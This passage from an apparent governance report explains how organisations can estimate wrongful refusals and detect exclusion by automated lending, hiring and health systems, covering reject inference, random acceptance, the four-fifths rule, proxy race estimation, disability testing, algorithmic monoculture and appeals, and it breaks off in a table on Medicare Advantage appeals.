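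An organisation can sometimes improve a system without knowing the missing outcomes. In their 2026 work on selective labels, Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in approval rates between two groups. They give a test for whether at least one possible set of missing outcomes would make an existing algorithm a best available compromise between accuracy and fairness. If none would, they construct another algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The work is a draft and does not yet apply the method to real cases.

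Leniency comparisons don't work when one model applies one cut-off to everyone, because there are no lenient or strict reviewers to compare. An employer that replaces 50 recruiters with a single model therefore stops producing the data that could reveal the recruiters' mistakes or the model's. It can restore variation in leniency by randomly assigning applicants to a higher or lower cut-off, which amounts to random acceptance near the threshold.

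### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to estimate what would have happened to declined applicants from the outcomes of similar people they accepted, a practice known as reject inference. It produces an estimate for each declined applicant using only the lender's records of both groups, so it requires no new loans.

Suppose a lender accepted 100 of 150 applicants with the same income, debts and credit history, and 90 of the 100 repaid. It then assumes that 45 of the 50 it declined would have repaid too. A variant called reweighting leaves out the declined cases and gives more weight to accepted people of a kind the organisation rarely accepts. If recruiters interview one in 20 applicants of a certain type, each one they interview counts as 20. Li and colleagues used this method to estimate the hiring rates in the table above.

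Both versions assume that, among people with the same recorded details, those accepted and those declined would have turned out alike. This can fail if reviewers used information that nobody recorded. If a loan officer declined those 50 applicants because their payslips looked forged, far fewer than 45 would have repaid, but if the officer disliked their accents, about 45 would have. The lender's files would look the same in both cases. In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, the model scores applicants favourably, but staff reject them because of a court judgment for debt, which is not among the model's inputs.

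The assumption is more plausible when reviewers see little that isn't in the database. The recruiters in the hiring study never met the applicants and worked from a standardised online form. But they did see which university each applicant had attended, while the researchers' models used only broader categories, such as whether it was highly ranked. Li and colleagues therefore also compared strict and lenient recruiters, and found no sign that recruiters were skilled at using such extra information.

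An automated system with a fixed cut-off avoids the problem of unrecorded information, but it leaves the lender with no accepted applicants below the cut-off to compare with those it declined. The method Chang and Wiens developed for medical testing has the same limit. It adjusts its estimates for untested patients according to how likely they were to be tested, but it can't improve the estimate for a patient who had no chance of being tested.

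#### How well the guesses worked

Most studies of reject inference test it on accepted applicants, which Kozodoi and colleagues consider misleading. They checked each method against the real outcomes of loans that Monedo had approved at random. The table shows the share of loans that would have gone bad if Monedo had accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants with the best scores.

| How the researchers treated declined applicants in training | Bad loans among those accepted |
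|---|---|
| Assumed that all of them would default | 31.4% |
| Filled in outcomes using credit bureau scores | 25.1% |
| Ignored them | 23.9% |
| Reweighted the accepted applicants | 23.5% |
| Filled in outcomes for a carefully chosen few | 22.1% |

The researchers' own method performed best. It leaves out declined applicants who are very unlike the accepted ones, and labels others only when a simple model can classify them with confidence. But it lowered the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points. Several established methods did worse than ignoring declined applicants. In simulations, an older statistical correction designed for unrecorded information did better than the new method only when staff overrode more than about a fifth of the model's decisions.

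Kozodoi and colleagues had more success in estimating a model's accuracy. They gave each declined applicant a random outcome, with odds based on the applicant's earlier score, and measured the model's accuracy on accepted and declined applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, their estimate was off by about 0.01, compared with about 0.12 when the model was tested only on accepted applicants.

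A committee could use this method to get a realistic accuracy figure, but should not use it to look for wrongful refusals, because the odds come from the lender's own scores. If the model wrongly rates members of group B as bad risks, the method will fill in loan defaults for them, and the model will appear to have been right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose an alternative with a similar weakness. Their method estimates which cases nearly all experts would decide the same way and treats those decisions as correct, which provides an answer even for people whom nobody accepts. In the hotline data, this helped a model recognise some high-risk cases that it had missed when trained only on whether the authorities later removed the child from home. But experts can share a bias, so an organisation checking whether it wrongly declined people can't assume that a refusal was right because nearly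 all experts would agree with it.

### Outcomes recorded elsewhere

A person refused by one lender may borrow from another, and a rejected candidate may get a similar job elsewhere. If the organisation can match its declined cases to a credit bureau's files or to employment records, it can see real outcomes without accepting any of them. The main drawbacks are the price of the data and the loss of privacy, since the organisation must keep identifiable records of people who never became customers or employees. Kozodoi and colleagues also see privacy as a difficult question for their own methods.

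The assumption is that people would have behaved with this organisation as they did with the other one. A borrower who repaid a small loan at a low interest rate might have defaulted on a larger or more expensive one. The people who found another lender also differ from those who did not. Suppose 1,000 of the invented lender's 4,000 declined applicants borrowed elsewhere and 900 of them repaid. That is 90%, but the outcomes for the other 3,000 are unknown, so the share of all 4,000 who would have repaid could be anywhere from 22.5% to 97.5%. If every lender refuses the same people, the method cannot estimate what would have happened to them, although they have the most at stake.

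There is much less evidence for this method than for the others. The closest test used credit bureau scores to fill in outcomes for declined applicants (see the table above), and it produced slightly more bad loans than ignoring those applicants did. But a bureau score is only a prediction based on past behaviour, so a record of actual repayments could well perform better.

In hiring, a job elsewhere shows that another employer wanted the person, but it is weak evidence of how well they did the work. Failure to find a job is even harder to interpret, because employers often buy screening tools from the same suppliers. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 60% of the Fortune 100 used the same hiring analytics firm, HireVue. Several rejections of one candidate may therefore repeat a single judgement.

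Health records are more promising, because a patient whom a model ranked as low-risk may later have a test or an emergency admission that shows the ranking was wrong. An insurer that refused to pay for rehabilitation can check its own claims data to see whether the patient soon returned to hospital. This doesn't show what the treatment would have achieved, but knowing what happened after the refusal is often more urgent for a board.

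### Objections to random acceptance

Random acceptance gives the clearest answers but raises the most serious ethical problems, including possible harm to the people accepted. Wei counts damage to a borrower's creditworthiness among the harms of a default. Of the 1,967 people Monedo approved at random, about 1,300 fell at least three months behind on payments, about 530 more than would have at the default rate of its normal borrowers. A lender that expects such results has a weak case for the experiment, even if the data would be useful.

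The lender can reduce the harm by making smaller loans, waiving late fees or not reporting defaults to credit bureaus. Each of these steps affects what the experiment measures. For example, people repay small loans more easily. The lender can also choose borrowers only from applicants just below the cut-off. The result then applies only to them, but it may be enough for a board that is deciding whether to move the cut-off slightly. One argument for the experiment is that 170 of the invented lender's 200 borrowers got a loan they could repay and would not otherwise have had.

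Another objection is that a lottery can give one applicant a loan and decline another with the same score. But the declined applicant loses nothing, since the lender would have declined them anyway, and everyone in the draw gets a chance they did not have before. This reply is weaker where places are limited. If an employer can hold only 50 interviews, giving five of them to randomly chosen candidates means dropping five others.

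Oversampling a group is legally sensitive because it makes a person's chances depend on their ethnicity, sex or disability. Li and colleagues note that explicit quotas often face legal challenges, and that a model that uses race as an input can treat applicants differently because of it. When they removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the uncertainty bonus, the Black and Hispanic share of its interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 10%. The invented lender could avoid selecting by group if it drew a larger sample from everyone it declined. It would need to accept about 1,330 people to include 200 members of group B, and about 200 of all those accepted would default. Rules might also forbid it from lending to people who cannot afford to repay, and it would have to leave those applicants out of the draw.

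Random acceptance is unacceptable in some settings, whatever the safeguards. Releasing defendants by lot, or hiring pilots or surgeons who had failed a competence test, could endanger people who had no say in the matter. A clinic should not give a risky drug to patients for whom it is probably unsuitable just to test its selection model. By contrast, offering a harmless diagnostic test to a few patients whom a model rated as low-risk exposes them to little more than inconvenience and a possible false alarm.

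Not experimenting also has drawbacks. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* suggests that decision-makers may become harsher because they see only the mistakes that follow lenient decisions. The hypothetical lender sees its 300 defaults, but without some form of experiment it would not learn that it had refused roughly 3,400 good customers.

### Which method suits which decision

The choice depends mainly on how much harm a wrong acceptance does and whether human reviewers still differ in how they decide.

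| Decision | Most suitable method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small consumer loans with a fixed cut-off | Random acceptance, with more people from small groups where the law allows it | Borrowers who default |
| Large loans, such as mortgages | Random acceptance just below the cut-off, or repayment to other lenders | Slow results; people whom every lender refuses |
| Choosing whom to interview | Extra interviews at random or for applicants the model is unsure about; comparison of recruiters where chance assigns them | Interviewers' time and their own biases |
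| Bail and child protection | Comparison of lenient and strict decision-makers | People whom even the most lenient would decline |
| Medical tests and follow-up care | Random offers where the test or care is safe; later health records | Patients who leave the health system |
| Benefits and insurance claims | A second review of a random sample of refusals | Evidence missing from the file |

For benefits and insurance claims, unlike the other decisions, the main question is usually whether the person met the rules on the day of the refusal. A careful reviewer can often establish that from the file without predicting anything. Reject inference is not the best choice for any of these decisions, though it can give a committee a more realistic accuracy figure while it waits for better evidence. The committee should not treat the outcomes that reject inference fills in as evidence that the refusals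 were right.

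## Comparing groups to detect systematic exclusion

The easiest check for systematic exclusion is to compare approval rates between groups, because a lender can do this without knowing whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The comparison does not explain why the rates differ, and a lender cannot make it if nobody recorded applicants' groups.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

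The impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the highest group's. In the invented lender's second quarter it was 40% / 62% = 0.64, so applicants from group B were about two thirds as likely to get a loan as applicants from group A.

The US four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. It comes from 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, and analysts in lending and other fields have adopted it. To reach 0.8, the lender would have needed to approve about 50% of group B, or roughly 100 more people than it did. The threshold is a convention, so a ratio just above it, such as 0.81, doesn't prove that the decisions were fair.

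The impact ratio can also look reassuring when a system approves nearly everyone. Suppose an insurer pays 99% of claims from one group and 96% from another. The impact ratio is 0.97, but the insurer refuses 1% of claims from the first group and 4% from the second, a fourfold difference. A committee overseeing such a system should also ask for the ratio of refusal rates.

The four-fifths rule is losing its official status in US employment law, though its arithmetic remains useful to a committee. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, voted two to one on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) describes the measure as a final rule.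 Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately screens out one group without a good job-related reason. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC did not expect the change to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

### Small groups and chance

A gap can arise by luck, so analysts usually add a significance test. The standard one divides the difference in approval rates by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

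z = (difference in approval rates) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the approval rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. If z is 1.96 or more, a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time between groups with the same underlying rate. For the lender, p is 0.60 and z is 0.222 / 0.0163, or about 13.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

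Now suppose the lender also knows of ten applicants who use a screen reader, and approves four of them. Compared with group A, the impact ratio is again 0.64, but z is only 1.4. Even if these applicants had the same chance of approval as group A, the lender would approve four or fewer in about 13% of quarters. The ratio can also miss a real difference. If their true chance were only 40%, the lender would approve at least five in about 37% of quarters, and the ratio would pass the four-fifths test.

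With ten applicants, a lender that relied on the ratio alone would get a false alarm in about one in eight fair quarters and miss more than a third of the unfair ones. Combining quarters helps because the sample is larger. If the lender approved 16 of 40 such applicants over a year and group A's approval rate stayed the same, z would be 2.9.

In a large group, the ratio can look acceptable even when the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the lender had approved 52% of group B's 1,000 applicants and 61% of group A's 9,000, the ratio would be 0.85, but z would be 5.5. At group A's approval rate, about 90 more people in group B would have received loans. With millions of cases, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. A board paper should therefore give the ratio, the test result and the number of people affected.

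### Gaps that an overall figure hides

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed real decisions from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each application, the software either recommended the applicant or did not, and recruiters were unlikely to pay any attention to applicants it did not recommend.

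Researchers at pymetrics had compared groups across all applications and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the combined data. They then tested each position separately, following the US guidelines, and counted a position as adverse if it failed both the four-fifths rule and the significance test.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
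|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Share of positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had matched the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, which reduced the share of positions adverse to Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before a client uses it and the games contain no overt information about race.

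An employer that buys such a tool should therefore ask for figures on its own vacancies, because a vendor's overall figure may be accurate without reflecting the results for those vacancies. The official guidance for New York City's hiring audits appears to allow the same kind of pooling across employers.

### What a gap in approval rates does not settle

Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose the lender approves 70% of requests for small loans and 30% of requests for large ones in both groups. If 80% of group A's applicants and 25% of group B's ask for small loans, the overall approval rates are 62% and 40%. These match the second quarter's figures, even though the two groups have the same approval rate for each type of loan.

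Groups may also differ in income, debts or experience, and analysts often adjust for such differences before comparing approval rates. But adjusting for a factor can hide exclusion if the system excludes people through that factor. Goodman's *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* gives the example of a hiring tool designed to find people with good attendance, which may learn to screen out applicants who show signs of illness or possible pregnancy. An analyst who compared only applicants with the same predicted attendance might find no gap, because the tool has already predicted worse attendance for the applicants it screens out.

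Two other comparisons use what happened to people, or would have happened, instead of adjusting for their characteristics.

#### Approval among people who would have repaid

One comparison is of each group's acceptance rate among people who would have succeeded. If a lender refuses a larger share of good customers from one group than from another, a difference in the groups' average risk cannot excuse it. Arnold and colleagues' study of bail, described above, made this kind of comparison between defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

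The lender needs estimates for its declined cases to do this. Its random acceptance experiment suggested that 85% of the 4,000 people it declined, or 3,400, would have repaid. The table shows two ways those 3,400 people could be split between the groups, assuming that 5% of borrowers in each group default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 5,320 | 380 |
| Case 1: declined but would have repaid | 2,890 of 3,400 (85%) | 510 of 600 (85%) |
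| Case 1: approval rate among everyone who would have repaid | 65% | 43% |
| Case 2: declined but would have repaid | 3,160 of 3,400 (93%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Case 2: approval rate among everyone who would have repaid | 63% | 61% |

In the first case, good customers from group B are much less likely to get a loan. In the second, the difference almost disappears. The approval rates, default rates and overall share of wrongful refusals are identical in both cases, so a committee needs a separate estimate of wrongful refusals for each group to tell the cases apart.

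#### Outcomes just above the cut-off

The other comparison is between the riskiest people the organisation accepted from each group. If the lender holds everyone to the same standard, borrowers who only just qualified should repay about equally often in each group. If those from group B repay more often, the lender is holding group B to a higher standard.

The repayment rate of all borrowers, which every lender has, can give the wrong answer when the distribution of risk differs between groups, a problem known as infra-marginality. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people apply to a lender that knows each applicant's true chance of repaying.

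| Chance of repaying | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 50 |
| 82% | 10 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 |

A lender accepts older applicants who are at least 80% likely to repay, but requires 85% from younger ones. It therefore refuses 20 younger people with an 82% chance of repaying and lends to every older person with the same chance. Comparing average repayment rates would make it look more lenient towards the young, because 95% of its 80 older borrowers repay and only 91% of its 60 younger ones do. Comparing the borrowers nearest each cut-off shows the stricter standard for the young, because 82% of the older ones repay and 90% of the younger ones do.

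The same objection applies to comparing refusals among people who would have succeeded. A group with many members just below the cut-off will have more good customers refused, even if the same cut-off applies to everyone and the scores are accurate.

Checking only borrowers near the cut-off leaves few people to compare. The lowest-scoring tenth of the lender's second-quarter borrowers might include only 40 from group B, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A lender can also pass the test while using crude information. If it judged everyone in group B by the average for their neighbourhood, the borrowers near the cut-off might repay at the expected rate even though many reliable people in poor neighbourhoods never got a loan. Comparing approval rates among good customers would be more likely to expose this exclusion.

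### The dispute over which measure shows unfairness

When groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all these measures at once, so someone has to choose which to prioritize, and that choice depends partly on values.

Approval rates are a reasonable starting point because they can be compared without estimates and without accepting the organisation's definition of success. Recorded outcomes can themselves result from unfair treatment. A group that lenders charge more will default more often, and a prejudiced supervisor will give good workers poor reviews. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the right test for any screening tool is the one in civil rights law, whether it measures what the job requires. Under that law, a gap in selection rates only begins the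 inquiry, and the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, as Liu and colleagues explain, the practice is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

Critics of comparing approval rates argue that a gap may reflect real differences in risk, and that pressure to close it can do harm. A lender could improve its ratio by approving people who will probably default and damage their credit records. It could also start treating applicants differently because of their ethnicity. These critics would rather check that the same standard applies to everyone, which is a reason to look at outcomes near the cut-off.

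US regulators have moved towards the second view. On 21 July 2026, a rule took effect from the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, that removed the "effects test" for disparate impact from the equal credit opportunity regulation. The test had been there since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change. Courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out. A case on disparate impact is also heading to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

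Much of the disagreement is about whether the outcome the system predicts is a fair standard. Repayment of a loan on ordinary terms is a reasonable standard, so a lender with good estimates for its declined cases can give the outcome measures considerable weight. A supervisor's rating is a much weaker one, and an employer that uses it to justify a gap in approval rates between groups may be repeating the supervisor's bias. In either setting, approval rates are worth reporting first, because a committee needs to see a gap before it can ask for an explanation.

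### When nobody has recorded the groups

All of these comparisons require the organisation to know who belongs to which group, and the law often makes that difficult.

US credit law generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race, ethnicity, religion or sex. The main exception is mortgages, where lenders must ask and report the answers. Lenders may also ask to test their own compliance. Congress required lenders to collect similar data for small-business loans, but the CFPB narrowed its rule in 2026, according to KPMG (2026). A US lender offering ordinary personal loans, like the one in the invented example, would usually have no record of its applicants' race.

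The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats data about ethnic origin and health, which includes most information about disability, as special categories. Organisations may not process such data without a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards that include deleting it afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

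US employers are also about to report less. On the same day as its vote on the selection guidelines, the EEOC voted 2-1 to end a 1966 requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year by job category. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had misused the data to favour some groups in hiring, and that the agency could still subpoena figures in an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said that "Erasing data won't erase discrimination" and that discrimination would become harder to prove. The reports covered employees and not rejected applicants, but they helped investigators decide which companies to examine.

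Even where asking is legal, many people do not answer. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, partly because employers could choose whether to let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the problem because they had to leave out any position with fewer than 30 applicants who stated their race.

Applicants who fear discrimination may not want to give an employer information it could use to discriminate against them, which Goodman describes as a double bind. Outcomes can be audited only if applicants disclose private information and let the organisation keep it, even when it rejects them. Goodman recommends double-blinding the data to balance privacy against fairness. An organisation can at least store the information separately, so that the people and software making the decisions have no access to it.

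#### Inferring race from surname and address

An organisation that lacks data on people's group membership can estimate it. The best-known method starts with census figures on the share of people with a given surname who belong to each ethnic group, then adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, and members of group B are four times as likely as members of group A to live in a particular neighbourhood. The odds that someone with that name and address belongs to group B are 0.4 × 4 to 0.6 × 1, or a probability of about 73%.

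The errors can be large. In 2014, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane tested the method on mortgage data in which borrowers had stated their race. When they counted borrowers as African American only if the method gave a probability of at least 80%, they identified fewer than a quarter of the African American borrowers. A lenders' trade association that objected to regulators' use of the method paid for the work, but the result is plausible because many African Americans share surnames with white Americans and live in mixed neighbourhoods. A lower threshold would identify more African American borrowers but also mislabel more people from other groups.

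Such errors usually make a gap look smaller. If a proxy correctly labels 70% of the lender's group B and wrongly places 5% of group A in it, the lender will count 1,150 people as group B, of whom 450 belong to group A. If the errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured approval rates will be 49% for group B and 61% for group A, and the impact ratio will be 0.79 instead of 0.64, just below the four-fifths threshold.

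The estimated gap can also be too large. The labels are most certain for people in segregated neighbourhoods, and if those neighbourhoods are poorer, the people labelled as group B will have lower approval rates than the rest of group B. A lender can therefore use a proxy to decide where to look more closely, but should not use the labels to make decisions about individuals. It should also check the proxy against any applicants whose group it knows.

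### Disability

Group comparisons are hardest to make for disability. Surnames and postcodes don't indicate it, many people don't disclose it, and US law generally bars employers from asking about it before making a job offer, except in some voluntary surveys. The category also covers people with very little in common. A timed game may disadvantage someone with a hand tremor but not a deaf applicant, while a video interview could do the reverse.

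Combining all disabled applicants into one group can hide the total exclusion of some of them. Suppose 100 of the lender's applicants are disabled and ten of these use a screen reader. A fault in the form makes the software record those ten applicants' incomes as zero, and the system declines them all. The lender approves the other 90 at group A's rate, so 56 of them get loans. The approval rate for disabled applicants is then 56%, the impact ratio is 0.90 and z is 1.3, so neither test raises a warning.

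If the lender knew which ten people used screen readers, it would see that all ten were refused. At group A's approval rate, the chance of this happening is about 1 in 17,000. So a lender can detect the complete exclusion of even a tiny group if somebody records who belongs to it. Statistics are much less useful when a system only lowers a small group's chances of approval, as the earlier example of four approvals out of ten showed.

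An organisation has to test its systems with disabled people as well as count results. It can pay people with different impairments to go through the whole process, from the advertisement to the decision, using their own equipment, and record where they get stuck or where the software misreads them. Some of these testers should clearly meet the criteria, so that a refusal suggests a fault in the process. The organisation should also test any alternative route it offers. If people who can't use the form are given a telephone number, for example, it should check that someone answers.

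Comparing groups is particularly important when an assessment measures something related to a disability. Pymetrics' games measure processing speed, among other traits. Goodman notes that online personality tests disadvantage people with learning difficulties, mental disabilities or neurodivergent conditions, and that game-style tests can require hand-eye coordination. A committee should ask whether the job requires the abilities needed to do well on the test.

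Analysts can also submit the same application twice with one detail changed, such as a two-year career break for illness. A fixed model gives the same score to the same input, so any difference in score must come from that detail. This test takes little work and requires no disability records, but it covers only the signs of disability that analysts think to test.

Neither kind of test shows what share of applicants is affected. If two of eight testers can't finish the form, the organisation knows about two faults but not how many applicants they affected. Paid testers may also be more experienced with technology than most applicants. But a fault that stops a qualified person from applying needs fixing however many people it affects, so a committee does not have to wait for a statistically significant result.

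### Exclusion that no single organisation can see

An organisation can pass every check above and still contribute to a serious exclusion, because it sees only its own decisions. A rejected candidate can usually apply elsewhere, but if the next employer uses the same software, the candidate may be rejected again.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three companies and ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, so its own error rate is 20% whichever two it rejects. If all three reject the same two, those two people get no job offers, but if each rejects a different two, everyone gets at least two offers.

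#### Experiments with shared data and commercial systems

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They proved that adopting a shared algorithm can make the decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for any one organisation using it alone. Their result is mainly about the quality of decisions. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the people affected and proposed a way to measure how concentrated the failures are:

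homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed people independently

If two systems each fail 20% of people, we would expect both to fail the same person 4% of the time by chance. If this happens 8% of the time, the measure is 2, because the rate is twice what chance predicts.

The researchers trained several models on credit data and US census data. In some runs the models shared training examples, and in others they used separate samples from the same source. Sharing examples generally concentrated the failures on the same people, although the error rates were nearly identical in both setups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. In the image experiments, models built from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared foundation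 model.

In the census data, the effect was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, for which the measure stayed close to 1. A regulator comparing racial groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails, and these people may share no trait that anyone would think to record.

Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 11 datasets, with three systems for each. The table shows three of the datasets. Its last column is the product of the three error rates, which is the share of cases that all three systems would get wrong if their errors were independent.

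| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | Failed by all three | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Recognising emotions in faces (AFNET) | 28%, 32%, 36% | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| Judging the tone of reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

Improving one system did little to fix the cases that all three got wrong. On average, only 10% of a system's improvements came on cases that the other two also got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. When Amazon's system corrected 303 of its errors on the reviews, none were cases that both competitors had also got wrong.

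These tasks are very different from hiring or lending. Some cases may also be harder for any system, though the researchers reply that people had no trouble labelling the examples they checked.

#### Repeated rejection in real hiring data

The pymetrics data show how the same applicant fared with different employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The software declined about 42% of applications on average, so if the four decisions were independent, roughly 3% of applicants would be declined for all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were declined for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, they still found more people rejected from every position than independent decisions would produce.

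Part of the explanation is that employers shared 42 of the models, so two applications could receive the same score. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect nearly a year of applications.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of fictitious applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This supports the idea that the shared vendor matters, but the two datasets also differ in countries, types of job and what counts as success, which could affect the comparison.

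The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 real applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but in practice people apply for far fewer jobs. If applicants applied somewhat more widely than they really did, they would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were unrelated.

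The study cannot show that the repeated rejections were wrong, because it has no independent measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs. It covers one vendor and an unusual type of test, and it does not include employers' final decisions.

#### Whether a shared algorithm excludes more people

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the view that sharing an algorithm leaves more people without work. If companies that share an algorithm have a fixed number of jobs to fill, they work down the same ranking and each hires the best candidate still available, so anyone one company passes over moves up the list for the next. If there are jobs for 90% of candidates, 10% will be left out whether the companies share an algorithm or not, though probably a different 10%. The paper accepts that a single algorithm is more likely than many to be biased against a particular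 group, but argues that separate algorithms can exclude its members in other ways.

*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) starts with a simple case where every company interviews the top scorers, so each applicant gets the same answer everywhere. Companies then compete for the same few people, which gives them a reason to look further down the list. The paper studies whether doing so makes outcomes less uniform.

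Both arguments fit a job market in which companies rank candidates and must fill their vacancies, but they fit a pass mark less well. Pymetrics' standard method recommended anyone who scored above 0.5, and an applicant below that line did not move up when others found jobs. The arguments fit loans and insurance even less well, because lenders and insurers do not have to fill a set number of places. If every lender relies on the same credit score and sets a similar cut-off, people below it may not get a loan from any of them.

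A governance body can't tell from its organisation's own records whether the applicants it declines are also declined elsewhere, but the vendor may be able to. The governance body could ask the vendor how many other clients use the same model, how long the vendor reuses an applicant's results, and what share of the applicants the organisation declined were also declined by every other client they applied to. The vendor could answer the last question with a percentage, without naming any applicant or client.

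## Complaints, appeals and re-checks of refused cases

People who think a refusal was wrong can complain or appeal, and an organisation can easily count how many do so and how many win. These counts cover only the people who objected, so to estimate how many refusals were wrong, the organisation has to re-check a random sample of all refusals, including uncontested ones.

### From refusal to appeal

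An appeal corrects a wrong decision only if the person gets through five steps.

| Step | Who tends to drop out |
|---|---|
| Being told | Job candidates who stay "under review" for ever; patients who never learn that a model ranked them as low-risk |
| Understanding the reason | People who receive only a standard phrase or a score, as OQ did from SCHUFA |
| Having time and help | People who are ill, work long hours or have nobody to help with the forms |
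| Appealing | People who expect to lose, or who can go elsewhere |
| Being heard | People whose appeal goes to a reviewer who defers to the original score |

If half the people drop out at each of the first four steps, only one in 16 appeals, and that person may not have a stronger case than the other 15. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, includes an example from traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, but won 63.9% of those appeals.

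An absence of complaints is even weaker evidence. If a system wrongly refuses 200 people and each has a 1% chance of complaining, there is a 13% chance that nobody complains. If each has a 0.2% chance, the chance that nobody complains rises to 67%. Watson, writing in TetraLogical, recommends checking which complaints about AI mention accessibility.

A successful appeal fixes one person's case but not necessarily the system. For example, officials running Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, ignored tribunal rulings against the scheme.

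### What 60 successful appeals establish

Suppose that, of the 4,000 applicants the invented lender declined in its second quarter, 100 appeal and 60 win. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the lender reverses, is 60%. A board can't conclude from this that the lender made 60 errors in total, or that 60% of all its refusals, which would be 2,400, were wrong.

The executive's figure leaves out any wrong refusals among the 3,900 people who did not appeal. It may also include refusals that were correct at the time, if some applicants won by sending a payslip that the lender had requested but never received. The critic's figure assumes that the people who appealed were typical. An applicant who finds someone else's debt on her credit file has more reason to appeal than one who knows she missed several payments. Even if the lender decided all 100 appeals correctly and every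 win corrected a real error, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 60 to 3,960.

A refusal can be correct under the lender's rules even if the applicant would have repaid. An appeal tests whether the lender applied those rules correctly to accurate facts, so an applicant who was correctly scored below the cut-off should lose. The random acceptance experiment tested whether people would have repaid, and suggested that about 3,400 of the 4,000 would have.

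### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans, private insurers' alternative to traditional Medicare, require almost all members to get approval in advance (prior authorisation) for some kinds of care. Insurers must report their decisions and appeals to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, so there is far more evidence about refusals here than in lending or hiring. The data do not separate decisions made by software from those made by people.

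KFF gives the following shares for 2024. The numbers of appeals are calculated from them.

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
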